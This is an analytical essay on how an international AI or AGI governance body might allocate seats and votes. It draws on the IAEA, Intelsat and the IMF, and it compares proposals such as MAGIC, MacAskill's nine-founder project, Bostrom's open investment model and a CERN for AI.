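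In *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2023), a UN University discussion paper, Hausenloy and Dennis argued for UN involvement in governing foundation models, the large general-purpose systems on which developers build other products. The UN's advisory body on AI was more hesitant. In its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, it considered an international AI agency and did not recommend one at that stage, though it thought states might need an institution with powers of verification and enforcement if the risks grew more serious.

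The Finnish and Norwegian declaration of September 2026 proposed exploring an institution with some of the IAEA's functions, but included no equivalent of Article VI. To copy that article, drafters would have to define "most advanced" for AI.

### Who counts as most advanced in AI

In 1988 an IAEA working group tried six ways of sharing out board seats: by the number of states in each area, population, nuclear power, research capability, production of source material, and financial contribution. It concluded that relying on any single factor was futile.

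For AI, three obvious measures favour different states. The table roughly groups states by where the main companies and plants are.

| Measure | Strongest claims | Who gains from the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Most capable models | United States, China | States with smaller developers, such as France, South Korea and Canada, compete for the places after a large gap |
| Computing power | United States, China | States with cheap energy and large data centres, such as the United Arab Emirates |
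| Chips and chip-making machines | Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan, United States | Suppliers that may have no frontier developer at all |

Each measure also needs a rule on whether location or ownership counts. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so Britain has a strong claim on the first measure if location counts and a much weaker one if ownership does. A Gulf state that hosts an American company's data centre is in the same position. Taiwan is the best-qualified candidate under the chip measure, but it belongs to neither the UN nor the IAEA, and China would object to giving it a seat.

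The IAEA set a precedent for giving suppliers board seats. Its first board had 23 members, including two from a list of uranium producers (Belgium, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Portugal) and one supplier of technical assistance. Belgium argued in 1956 that producers were entitled to seats because the agency could not exist without them. Burma worried that such seats would lead to a monopoly by a few countries, and an amendment that took effect in 1973 abolished the category. The Netherlands could make Belgium's argument today as the supplier of the machines that print advanced chips.

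The number of technical seats matters as much as how technical rank is measured. Nuclear expertise was spread widely enough to fill ten seats, but AI has only two frontier states. If an AI agency designated ten members, eight would be non-frontier states, and the United States and China would hold two votes on a board of 35. If it reserved technical seats for frontier states, there would be only two, and members would probably argue fiercely over the other seats. Pakistan proposed a similar rule for the IAEA in 1969, saying that only the nuclear-weapon states could claim permanent seats, but the proposal found little support.

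The regional top-up would bring in more states. Africa and Latin America would each get a technical seat under any of the three measures, however far their leading country was from the frontier. In the Middle East and South Asia, the choice of measure could decide which country got the seat, since computing power might favour the Emirates while a count of engineers and AI companies would favour India. The other country would have to compete for an elected seat and give it up after two years.

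The criteria for seats also create incentives. Canada, Japan and West Germany earned their places at the IAEA through civilian technology, so no state had to build a bomb to qualify. If a seat on an AI agency's board depended on having a frontier model, governments would have one more reason to enter the race that the agency was meant to restrain. A combined index of models, computing power and chips would weaken this incentive, but the weight given to each would determine who got the seats. In 1995 the IAEA set up a group of experts to work out criteria for its designated members. Two years later there was a fair measure of support for the list of criteria, but no agreement on how to weight them.

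## Votes in proportion to stake: Intelsat and the IMF

A designated seat guarantees a leading state a place on the IAEA board, but gives it only one vote in 35. Weighted voting instead ties a member's votes to its stake, such as how much it contributes financially or uses a shared system.

The argument for votes in proportion to stake is that a state able to build a technology without help has little reason to join a body where smaller states can outvote it. It gives up much less by joining if it has enough votes to block any important decision. The other members' minority of the votes gives them some influence as long as the leading state needs some of those votes to pass important decisions.

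Whether the leader needs others' votes depends on its share of the votes, *w*, and the share required to pass a motion, *T*. The leader can pass a motion alone if *w* is at least *T*, and can block one alone if *w* is greater than 1 − *T*. With 60% of the votes and a simple majority rule, it can do both, so nobody else's vote affects the outcome. If the threshold is 70%, it can still block any motion, but it needs another 10% of the votes to pass one.

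About a fifth of international organisations in the decades after the Second World War used weighted voting. Forethought tentatively concludes from its survey that Western allies would accept it for AI, partly because Britain and the Netherlands joined the China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with only about 3% and 1% of the votes. But shareholders in a bank expect votes in proportion to their investment, and the Dutch government might be less willing to accept 1% of the votes on a technology that could endanger its citizens.

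### Intelsat's opening terms

The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, or Intelsat, built and owned the first global network of communications satellites. Congress had created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), a private company, in 1962 to build such a network with other countries. Comsat raised $200 million from investors and ordered its first satellite before any foreign government signed up. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that a joint project to build AGI could copy much of this arrangement, and the philosopher William MacAskill has since drafted a treaty for such a project.

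The United States could have gone ahead alone, but it chose partners because it wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries, and because the likely alternative was a private network run by AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, which would have served mainly rich countries. It kept the first negotiations away from the UN, where it expected developing countries to ask for one vote each, and insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight to the Europeans.

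Intelsat's founders signed an interim agreement in August 1964. Each country's quota determined its payments, its ownership share and its votes on the governing committee. The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the opening quotas: 61.0% for the United States, 30.5% for the European founders together, and 8.5% for Canada (3.75%), Australia (2.75%) and Japan (2.0%). Forethought's figure of 60.1% for the United States seems to have two digits swapped.

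The negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than two thousand kilometres, which favoured the United States because of its calls to Hawaii and Guam. Soviet officials, who met the Americans in Geneva that June, complained that the method gave the United States a majority while taking little account of television.

The committee tried to act unanimously and otherwise decided by a majority of the votes cast. The United States could therefore settle ordinary business alone, such as whether to approve an individual ground station, provided enough other members attended to make a quorum. A stricter rule applied to fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, charges, the quotas of new members and Comsat's fee for managing the system. These decisions needed a share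 of the votes at least 12.5 percentage points above the largest member's, which meant 73.5% in 1964. All the other members together had 39%, so none of these decisions could pass without the United States.

If the committee had not agreed within 60 days, the margin fell to 8.5 points for decisions on budgets, contracts and launches in the early phases of the programme, and on the choice of satellite for the first global network. The table shows what the United States could do with different partners.

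| Partners of the United States | Votes they add | First 60 days (12.5 needed) | After 60 days (8.5 needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8.4 | Fails | Fails |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | Fails | Passes |
| France and West Germany | 12.2 | Fails | Passes |
| Britain and France | 14.5 | Passes | Passes |

Suppose Comsat wanted to award a launch contract that every European member opposed. With the support of Canada, Australia and Japan, it had 69.5% of the vote, four points less than it needed. After sixty days, the required share fell to 69.5%. The Europeans could therefore delay the contract but not stop it, unless they won over one of the other three countries.

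Charges for using the satellites were on the list of fourteen but had no 60-day fallback, so the European members could block an increase indefinitely if they voted together. They could only delay the early contracts and launches, which mattered more than charges to an American government in a hurry.

The agreement let new members hold up to 17% of the votes between them and reduced everyone else's quota in proportion. At that limit, the United States would have had 50.6% of the votes (61.0 × 0.83), still a majority. It would also have kept its veto, since all the others together could reach the largest member's vote plus 12.5 percentage points only if that member had 43.75% or less.

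Europe's position was less secure. Once newcomers from outside Europe held about 4.4% of the votes, they could join Canada, Australia and Japan in giving the United States the 12.5 points it needed, without any European votes. But newcomers first needed a quota of 1.5%, alone or as a group, to get onto the committee. Thirteen Arab countries, for example, shared one representative.

Forethought reports that the committee made most of its decisions unanimously, so we can't tell from the voting record how often the Americans gave way to avoid a defeat.

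### What changed in 1973

The founders had promised to replace the interim terms, and negotiations opened in Washington in February 1969. The definitive agreements came into force in 1973. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) set up three voting bodies and an executive staff.

| Body | Who sat on it | Votes | To pass a matter of substance | Main powers |
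|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | All member governments | One each | Two thirds of those voting | Amendments to the treaty, and recommendations on policy and on rival systems |
| Meeting of Signatories | The telephone administration or company that each government chose, or the government itself | One each | Two thirds of those voting | General rules on access and charges, if the Board recommended them |
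| Board of Governors | About 20 larger investors or groups, and up to five regional groups of small ones | By use of the system, with a maximum of 40% | Two thirds of the votes, from at least four governors; or all governors but three | Design, budgets, contracts and operations |

The Board made nearly all the decisions that cost money, and the United States could no longer control it. Even with the maximum of 40% of the votes, it needed at least three other governors and another 26.7% to pass anything. Although 40% is more than a third, it could not block a motion alone either. Under the second route, any 21 governors on a board of 24 could pass a motion, however few votes they held, so the United States needed three allies to stop one.

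The rules also helped small members. If a governor was entitled to more than 40% of the votes, the other governors shared the excess equally. For instance, if the United States had accounted for 52% of use, each of the other 23 governors on a board of 24 would have gained about half a percentage point. That would have tripled the voting weight of a governor who represented five countries with 0.05% each.

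Comsat lost the management of the system as well. It stayed on as manager under contract for six years, until 1979, when a director general appointed by the Board took over. The new management had to contract out as much technical work as was practicable, so Comsat could expect to keep earning money from Intelsat.

### Why Washington accepted

American officials had foreseen this. In a paper for the first talks with the Europeans in February 1964, which appears in the US State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, they wrote that US bargaining power "may well be at its peak during the early years", when the United States had a monopoly of rockets and satellite technology. They expected the Europeans to demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting Comsat run the interim one. The 1964 agreement accordingly committed the members to a conference on permanent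 terms. But it set no date for the interim terms to lapse, so the United States could have kept its majority for longer by refusing every proposal.

The United States decided that a permanent veto was not worth a quarrel. Doyle and Miller's *INTELSAT Conference Issues* (1968), a State Department position paper, concluded that the country could not obtain one because the Europeans and probably others would object too strongly. The Europeans had asked for a rule to stop any one, two or three of the largest members from imposing or blocking a decision. Doyle and Miller recommended trading the veto for something, such as a guaranteed period for Comsat as manager. They also preferred a rule against vetoes by a few members to a cut in American votes, since the United States could almost always find two or more allies on an important matter. The final text gave the Europeans the rule they had asked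 for and made Comsat manager for six years, but it also capped American votes.

The same paper advised giving the assembly, where each state would have one vote, anything that would raise its prestige except the basic decisions. It argued that an assembly "without much real power" would need equal voting for political reasons. Non-frontier states might remember this if someone offers them an equal vote in an AI assembly that has a board with weighted votes beneath it.

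Abbott Washburn, who led the American delegation in the final years of the talks, mentioned another reason in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985). Comsat knew that other countries' use of the system would grow faster than American use, so its share would fall in any case. The concession was also easier because the United States already had most of what it had wanted from control. Intelsat had chosen geostationary satellites, which could serve poor countries with simpler ground stations, and it achieved global coverage in 1969.

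Finally, the United States kept important powers outside the organisation. The agreement did not apply to satellites that a member built solely for national security. President Johnson's directive *NSAM 338* (1965) supported a single global system and reserved the right to refuse other countries space technology. The revised version, *NSAM 338-R*, extended the same limits to launching other countries' satellites. Members could also set up separate commercial systems after consulting Intelsat. The Assembly could find that a new system would do Intelsat significant economic harm, but this finding was only a recommendation. In 1985, when the US regulator had just approved several private systems, Washburn pointed out that the United States could go ahead whatever the other 109 members thought.

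Competition from such systems and from undersea cables eventually undermined Intelsat, and its members privatised it in 2001.

### How far satellites resemble AGI

Forethought presents Intelsat as evidence that a leading state will share control of a strategically important technology. It discusses several differences between satellites and AGI and thinks the model still applies. Two of those differences seem to weaken the comparison more than Forethought acknowledges.

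Military value is the more serious of the two. In 1964 the Pentagon wanted to share Comsat's satellites. The Europeans did not react strongly at first, according to US State Department records, but a British diplomat said their conference had judged the idea a "political non-starter". Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not take part in a system with half its capacity reserved for the American military. The American military eventually set up separate satellites for its classified traffic, so Intelsat's members had no vote on its most sensitive communications. An AGI project would find it much harder to separate civilian and military uses, because a model that can debug a bank's software can also be used to find weaknesses in an enemy's. If a government built a second, military AGI under its own control, the other members would have no say in most of what they would want to vote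 on.

Forethought's answer is to limit full membership, perhaps to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A larger outer group would get less access. This would make it easier to share secrets, but would leave states such as the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan without full membership.

The second difference concerns those states. For satellites, the United States needed other countries mainly to agree on radio frequencies and permit ground stations. For AGI, it needs chips from Taiwan and chip-making machines from the Netherlands, and many of the researchers it employs are foreign. Forethought infers that allies could negotiate better terms than they did in 1964, although the talks might take longer. That seems right, but the states with this bargaining power are the ones that a Five Eyes project would put in the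 outer group. Such a project would struggle to keep its membership small and trusted while also giving votes to its most important suppliers.

Governments also have less control over AI than they had over satellites. American agencies had developed much of the satellite technology and owned all the rockets, and Congress created Comsat to set up a commercial satellite system with other countries. Private companies own the leading AI models, so a government that wanted to include those models in a joint project would have to buy them, contract for their use or compel the companies to provide them.

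Forethought argues that agreement gets easier as the benefits grow, since even a small fraction of an enormous sum would be worth having. This explains why allies would join on poor terms. But larger benefits give the leader less reason to offer allies a share, because each percentage point it gives away is worth more.

The United States also faces a stronger rival in AI than it did in satellites. The Soviet Union lagged in communications satellites and had little use for an international network, and Intersputnik, the competing system it set up in 1971, stayed small. China is only months behind in AI, so an American-led project without China would face strong competition from the start, and Washington would see each extra vote for an ally as a possible delay.

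The United States gave up long-term influence over Intelsat in exchange for control of the early decisions, because it expected its lead to shrink. A government that expects its AI lead to grow has no reason to make that trade, as Forethought acknowledges. Even if Washington agreed, the other members might gain little. Intelsat's interim terms lasted eight and a half years, whereas Forethought thought in 2025 that AGI might arrive within five. If it did, a project on Intelsat's timetable would give allies better voting terms only some years after it had trained and released its most important model.

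### How the IMF counts votes

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in economic distress, and weighted voting is far more entrenched there than it ever was at Intelsat. Every member has a quota, which sets what it pays in and most of its votes. The unit is the special drawing right (SDR), a reserve asset based on a basket of currencies. A formula guides the size of the quotas:

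(0.50 × GDP + 0.30 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves), raised to the power 0.95

Each term is a country's share of the world total. GDP is a blend of 60% output at market exchange rates and 40% output adjusted for differences in prices. Openness measures the money that flows in and out for trade, income and transfers. Variability measures how much a country's receipts and capital flows fluctuate, and reserves are the country's holdings of foreign currency and gold. The exponent slightly favours small countries by reducing the ratio between two countries' totals, for example from 200 to about 153. The result only guides members, who negotiate the actual quotas.

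An IMF member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota. Every member also gets the same number of basic votes, which together make up about 5.5% of the total. The American quota is SDR 82.99 billion, according to Intelpoint's *The U.S. holds the largest IMF quota at 82.99 billion SDRs*, which gives the United States about 829,900 votes, plus fewer than 1,500 basic votes. Tuvalu's quota of SDR 2.5 million gives it 25 votes, so nearly all of its votes are basic votes.

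Each of the IMF's 191 members has a governor, usually its finance minister or central bank head, but the governors normally meet only once a year. An Executive Board of 25 directors runs the IMF from day to day. The largest members each have their own director, while the others form groups that each elect one. A group's director must cast all its votes as a block. Barbados, for example, shares a director with Canada, Ireland and several Caribbean neighbours, and its votes count towards the position that director takes even if Barbados disagrees. Pooling votes may give a small state access to the Board, but it is a weak form of decision right.

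The board looks for consensus and seldom holds formal votes. When it does vote, most decisions, including loans, require a simple majority, so no country can veto a loan alone. Some decisions require 70% of the votes. Changing quotas or amending the IMF's charter requires 85%, and three fifths of the members must also accept an amendment. The United States has 16.5% of the votes and is the only country that can block these changes alone.

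### Quota reform in 2026

The table compares four members' shares of the world economy with their shares of IMF votes. The economic shares are adjusted for price differences and come from International Intrigue's *Is the IMF ready for reform?* The vote shares follow from the quotas and basic votes.

| Member | World economy | Quotas | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 15.3% | 17.4% | 16.5% |
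| China | 18.9% | 6.4% | 6.1% |
| India | 7.5% | 2.75% | 2.6% |
| Germany | 3.2% | 5.6% | 5.3% |

China and India together produce over a quarter of the world's output at purchasing power parity but have less than 9% of the IMF's votes. Japan still has slightly more votes than China. The American share is harder to criticise, since the United States accounts for about a quarter of the world economy at market exchange rates. The choice of exchange rate can therefore change the share some members could claim by several percentage points, and members have argued about it.

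IMF members last agreed to change their relative shares in 2010. The change took effect only in 2016 because the White House and Congress took five years to reach an agreement, according to the Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*. In December 2023 members agreed to raise every quota by half. The Bretton Woods Committee notes that this plan leaves the distribution of votes and the American veto unchanged, so the shares in the table are the same with or without the increase. The governors also asked the board to propose ways of realigning the quotas by a deadline of June 2025. A year after that deadline, the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) contrasted China's economic rise with its "static voting power".

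The rules cause the delay. A country can refuse a cut in its own quota, and the United States can block any redistribution, including one that would take its share of the votes below 15% and end its veto.

Under Intelsat's permanent rules, a member's share followed its use of the system, and the organisation recalculated the shares regularly without needing anyone's approval. Ordinary domestic traffic added to a member's investment but not to its votes, so a large country could not gain votes on the Board by moving its domestic telephone calls onto Intelsat's satellites.

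A treaty on AI could adopt either method. A state that expects to fall behind would prefer fixed shares, while one that expects its share of the chosen measure to grow would prefer votes that follow it. Automatic adjustment might not help non-frontier states. If votes followed computing power, the United States and China might increase their shares every year, and other states would need a cap like Intelsat's 40% limit. Votes based on use would probably favour India, Brazil and other populous countries as more of their people took up AI.

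But a country's use of a frontier model depends on whether the developer's government allows it. When the United States cut off foreign access to Mythos in June 2026, use in the fifteen partner countries stopped as well. If votes had followed use, Washington could have reduced its partners' votes with the same order. Drafters could prevent this by averaging use over several years and ignoring any fall that another member caused.

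## Seats and votes in a joint AGI project

Some writers want governments to own the AGI developer jointly. Non-frontier states would then vote as co-owners on what to train and release, instead of trying to influence a company subject to another country's law. The project would need a rule for dividing the votes, which one early proposal lacked.

### MAGIC

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an institution that alone could develop advanced AI. Member states would ban every other training run above a set amount of computation (the paper suggests 10²⁴ arithmetic operations) and require cloud companies to enforce the ban. They would also deny advanced chips to states that stayed out or broke the rules. The research would take place in one heavily guarded facility with no internet connection, in a neutral country such as Singapore.

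The main argument for giving a joint AGI project a monopoly is safety. A model can become dangerous while it is still in training, so inspecting finished models may come too late, and somebody has to be able to abort a run in progress. A monopoly would also let the project's researchers stop building until they had shown that their current system was safe, because no rival could overtake them.

MAGIC would be open to all states, and members would share the benefits equitably. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific results, such as new medicines, which cost almost nothing to pass on to another country. They also think that states left behind in a technology race could "meaningfully influence the direction of AI development" by joining. But the paper contains no voting rule, so it is unclear how Kenya, for example, would use this influence.

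Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that inclusion may trade off directly against security, since wider access to the research makes misuse harder to prevent. They suggest that many states take part in the ban but few in the most advanced research. They expect states to join even without access to that research, for the economic benefits and greater safety. Most members would then have given up the right to build frontier AI in return for a share of the benefits rather than a decision right.

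The trade-off is weaker for votes than for access. A government could vote on whether to release a model without holding the weights or knowing how the researchers trained it, but it would have to rely on what people inside the facility told it about the risks.

### MacAskill's nine founders

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), William MacAskill proposes an American-led project modelled on Intelsat, in which votes are based on ownership. He includes a draft treaty but warns that many of the details are probably wrong.

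The plan has nine founding members. Five are the Five Eyes allies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and the other four are countries MacAskill considers essential to the supply of chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Including these four partly solves the problem that a Five Eyes project would exclude its suppliers. MacAskill leaves out Taiwan, another chip supplier, to make China more likely to join, though Taiwan could invest under the name "Chinese Taipei", perhaps at a reduced price in exchange for providing chip factories. China, the European Union and all other countries could join as non-founding members. No country in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East is a founder, nor is France or India.

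Members would need the project's permission to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the development. Forethought divides the ownership like this:

| Holder | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10%, half in equal shares and half by population | Unclear for non-members |
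| Buyers, including non-founding countries, companies and individuals | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only |

A country outside the project is in good standing if it has verifiably not trained a model above the threshold without permission and has not attacked a member. Besides its equity, it would get restricted access to the project's models and a promise that members will not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would cut off all AI-related trade with outside countries that are not in good standing.

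Most decisions take a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. For major decisions, MacAskill wants two thirds of the votes and also the agreement of two thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. The major decisions include:

- which company develops the AI, and whether to give a private company the intellectual property;
- limits on the AI's governing principles, such as a rule that it must not be loyal to any one country or person;
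- when to deploy a model, and when to release its weights;
- whether to exclude a state that wants to join, and whether a non-member is in good standing;
- amendments to the treaty, and enforcement.

The list omits the decisions to start a training run and to let a member train a large model outside the project. Since everything else takes a simple majority, the United States alone could apparently start a run, or refuse a Canadian company permission for its own. The members would adopt a safety policy for development by a two-thirds vote, but that policy would restrain training only as far as they had agreed in advance. The draft also doesn't define deployment. If the word covers only release to customers, the United States could use an unreleased model for AI research inside the project without asking the other founders.

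### Passing and blocking major decisions

MacAskill includes the requirement that six founders agree in his summary and main table, but leaves it out of the draft treaty in the appendix. The omission is presumably an oversight, though it makes a great difference to the other founders.

With the requirement, any four founders can block a major decision. Canada, Japan, the Netherlands and New Zealand could together stop the United States from publishing a model's weights, however few votes they held. Without it, the outcome depends on shares of the vote, and those depend on which shares count towards the total. MacAskill gives companies no votes but doesn't specify whether a two-thirds majority means two thirds of all equity or only of the equity that votes. If only voting equity counts, there are four possibilities:

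| Who holds the 23% | Does the 10% vote? | Voting equity | US share | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 100 | 52.0% | 67.0% |
| Countries | No | 90 | 57.8% | 74.4% |
| Companies, or nobody yet | Yes | 77 | 67.5% | 87.0% |
| Companies, or nobody yet | No | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

In the first row, the United States needs another 14.7 percentage points to reach two thirds, and the other eight founders together have 15. The nine founders could therefore narrowly pass a major decision against the votes of the rest of the world. If the eight divided their 15% equally, each would have 1.875%. If one of them dissented, the United States and the other seven would have 65.1% and would need votes from outside the group.

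Under the rule in the appendix, a large buyer of equity could easily give the United States the remaining votes it needs for major decisions. If China bought 15% of the equity, which the draft doesn't forbid, the two countries could settle every major decision and the other eight founders could not stop them. Under the rule in the summary, the two would still need the support of five more founders.

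In the last two rows, the United States has more than two thirds of the voting equity and could make every major decision alone. Denying votes to companies would mainly benefit the United States, because its share of the remaining votes would rise. Its share is also higher while the 23% is unsold, as it would be at the start. The members would have to choose a developer and agree on the AI's first set of principles early on, perhaps before any other country had bought a stake. To bring the United States below two thirds, other countries would have to buy just over one percentage point of equity if the reserved 10% carried votes, and just over eleven if it did not.

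The United States has a majority and a veto in all four cases. Everyone else combined has at most 48% of the vote, so the other founders could block the project from deploying a model but could never order it to halt a training run.

### What India and Barbados would get

The plan offers most of the world a share of the reserved 10%. The 184 or so UN members outside the founding group have about 7.5 billion people. The table's figures apply if all of these states are in good standing and the founders take nothing from the reserve.

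| Country | From the equal half | From the population half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barbados | 0.027% | 0.0002% | 0.027% |
| Kenya | 0.027% | 0.04% | 0.07% |
| Brazil | 0.027% | 0.14% | 0.17% |
| India | 0.027% | 0.98% | 1.0% |

A country needs more than 1% of the investment in the project to get a seat on its board. Thirty-seven states the size of Barbados would need to combine their shares to reach 1%, and the plan doesn't mention pooling shares to get a seat, which Intelsat allowed. India's share would be almost exactly 1%. It would fall to about 0.9% if the founders also drew on the reserve, and rise to about 1.2% if China lost its good standing.

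But the reserved shares are given for free and the threshold refers to investment, so India would probably still have to invest to get a board seat. Forethought says the largest training run will likely cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade on current trends. If the project raised that much, a 1% stake would cost $10 billion. India could afford that, but it is more than Barbados produces in a year.

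Even some founders might miss the threshold for a board seat. MacAskill doesn't divide the 15% among the eight, but he wants founders to invest in proportion to their equity. If the division followed the size of their economies, New Zealand would get about 0.2%. It would count as one of the nine founders in a major decision but have no seat on the board that ran the project.

It is also doubtful that the reserved shares would carry votes for states that don't join. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as one of the extra benefits for members, and it promises non-members only a fraction of the profits. Non-members could lose even that, because the members decide who is in good standing. Votes based on use have the same weakness, since Washington could reduce them by cutting off access to a model.

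### Why the United States gets 52%

MacAskill calls the membership "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but thinks it may still be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control over AGI. The alternative he has in mind is one country making all the decisions. His view assumes, as he explains in a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, that the project cannot succeed without the United States and that the United States would not accept less influence. If the United States would accept 45%, the case for giving it a majority is much weaker. It did eventually accept a 40% limit at Intelsat, though by then it already had most of what it wanted.

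According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), an international project can bring most of its benefits even if other countries influence only a few decisions. The United States would make the rest, which should make the plan easier to accept and less bureaucratic. MacAskill expects most of the gains to come from giving the project a monopoly on developing AGI, at least for a short time, so that it could slow down at dangerous moments, and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. To reduce that risk, he wants no single country to control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

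His list of major decisions gives fairly good protection against dictatorship. A government that wanted to use the AI to seize power would need to change the AI's principles to make it loyal to that government, and four founders could refuse to approve the change. The list does less to help the project slow down. The members could slow deployment, but the United States would mostly decide whether to slow training.

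Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI progress accelerates enough once AGI exists, the first project to build it could become a de facto world government, because nobody else could resist it. Forethought thinks this possibility strengthens the case for fixed, weighted votes.

It rejects one vote per country because that would give each of about a hundred small countries at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. But MacAskill's shares are just as lopsided in the other direction. Giving 52% of the equity to about 350 million Americans and 1% to nearly 1.5 billion Indians would give an American more than 200 times the weight of an Indian.

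Forethought rejects one vote per person because, after AGI, a country might be able to increase its population very fast, with digital citizens or with artificial wombs and robot carers, and so take over the project. Fixed shares would prevent this, but Forethought acknowledges that they could become badly out of proportion as populations changed.

Forethought also prefers a coalition of democracies to a project that represents everyone. One argument is that going from a single ruler to a coalition of a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while going from that coalition to all eight billion people adds only about another factor of ten. The second step looks small because it is measured in multiples, but it adds more than seven billion people, far more than the first. The argument also concerns the range of moral views in the project, so it has no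 bearing on the claim of a state that wants a vote because a bad release could harm its citizens.

A second argument draws on a survey in 24 countries, in which 64% of respondents thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to take part in a joint project, 31% thought so. These answers may be some evidence of how long a member would stay democratic, but they are very little evidence of how its government would vote on releasing a model.

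The shares are supposed to be temporary. The draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI's development or by 2045, whichever comes first. Forethought expects people to design better institutions once AGI can help them. But the draft has no penalty for missing the deadline, and the United States could veto any amendment. The members might be renegotiating control of a future world government after one of them had run the project with AGI for up to five years.

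MacAskill argues that other countries have reason to join a project in which the United States needs nobody else's vote for most decisions, because otherwise they would have even less control over AGI and get fewer of its benefits, and could at worst lose all power over their own affairs. That may well be true, but it is a reason to accept almost any offer, including one with 70% for the United States and no list of major decisions.

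MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since he first wrote the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that automated AI research will speed up progress only moderately, and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

### Buying votes in a company

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) describes a model in which states would get votes by buying shares, on the stock market, in the company developing AGI. The company would probably be American, but foreign governments, investment funds and individuals could own part of it, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any single country. The model could start without a treaty, which Bostrom considers a major advantage if AGI is close.

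A government's votes would depend on the class of share it could buy, so it could own a large part of the company and still have little control. Bostrom describes three classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, the last of which could go to founders. Suppose the founders held just 1% of the shares, all in the 1,000-vote class, and everyone else held one-vote shares. The founders would have 91% of the votes, and a country that had bought the full 20% of the company allowed would have less than 2%. Bostrom stresses that the numbers are only an illustration and that he would like votes to be widely spread.

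Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient to compare his open investment model with an American government project. The coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. The figure would be 0.96 for a national project in which every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any, so open investment is slightly more equal on this measure. But the comparison assumes that influence is proportional to ownership. MacAskill's plan would also score better than a national project, even though the US government would make every ordinary decision alone under both.

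Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence per person, but argues that they would have even less under the realistic alternatives. Governments and charities could also buy shares on their behalf. A commenter on the forum post *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* objected that the model would legitimise a huge windfall for a small group who, in the commenter's view, had made a catastrophe more likely.

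Bostrom thinks a company has two main advantages over a project like Intelsat. It can use existing corporate law, which courts and investors trust. It also gives rich and well-connected people, including Americans, a personal reason to oppose a government seizure. MacAskill's plan would get some of this protection, since companies and individuals can invest in it too.

But the American government would keep its ordinary powers over a company. It could block the deployment of a model or halt development until the company met its safety standards. Its existing rules on foreign investment also let it limit foreign holdings or their voting rights. Foreign shareholders might therefore help set the company's plans, but Washington alone would decide which plans were allowed. Four founders in MacAskill's plan would have a stronger right than these shareholders, at least on paper.

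### Projects without a frontier state

Some European proposals avoid American dominance by leaving the United States out. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a public laboratory for the EU and a few trusted partners, including Britain, Switzerland and Canada. The laboratory, named after the physics laboratory that European governments run together near Geneva, would cost an estimated €30–35 billion over its first three years.

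Each member country would nominate one political representative to the board, and a supermajority would have to approve the nominee. Votes could depend partly on how much each country invested, and major decisions would require a weighted supermajority. The European Commission might have an extra seat to break ties. The board would appoint the executive director, set the terms of membership and approve important decisions on scaling up and distributing models. The director would run the laboratory from day to day, and two boards of independent experts would advise and carry out audits. Countries could join as partial members, with access only to less sensitive work, but only full members would have voting rights.

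Allocating only some of the votes by investment can help small members a great deal. Suppose 33 countries joined, with half the votes divided equally and the other half in proportion to investment. A country that paid 30% of the costs would have 16.5% of the votes, and one that paid 0.1% would have about 1.6%, sixteen times its share of the costs. MacAskill also divides part of his reserve equally, but that part is only 5% of the total.

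Petropoulos and colleagues also want the laboratory to adopt a plan that specifies how its governance will change as its models become more capable. For example, releasing a model that crossed a given threshold might require an additional approval. This seems better than MacAskill's timetable, because the stricter rules would come into force when the dangerous capability appeared, and the members would have agreed on them before anyone knew who would gain from them.

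*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader case for such a project. It addresses "bridge powers", mid-sized economies with substantial AI resources, and argues that collective governance would protect their sovereignty better than importing models or backing national champions. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, but some of them have already moved to American companies and would have to be persuaded to leave.

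Members of these projects would have full decision rights, but only over the models their project builds. A vote on a European model, for example, would not delay a release in California. The rights would matter more if the project got close to the frontier, because its members could then control an important model and would have something to bargain with.

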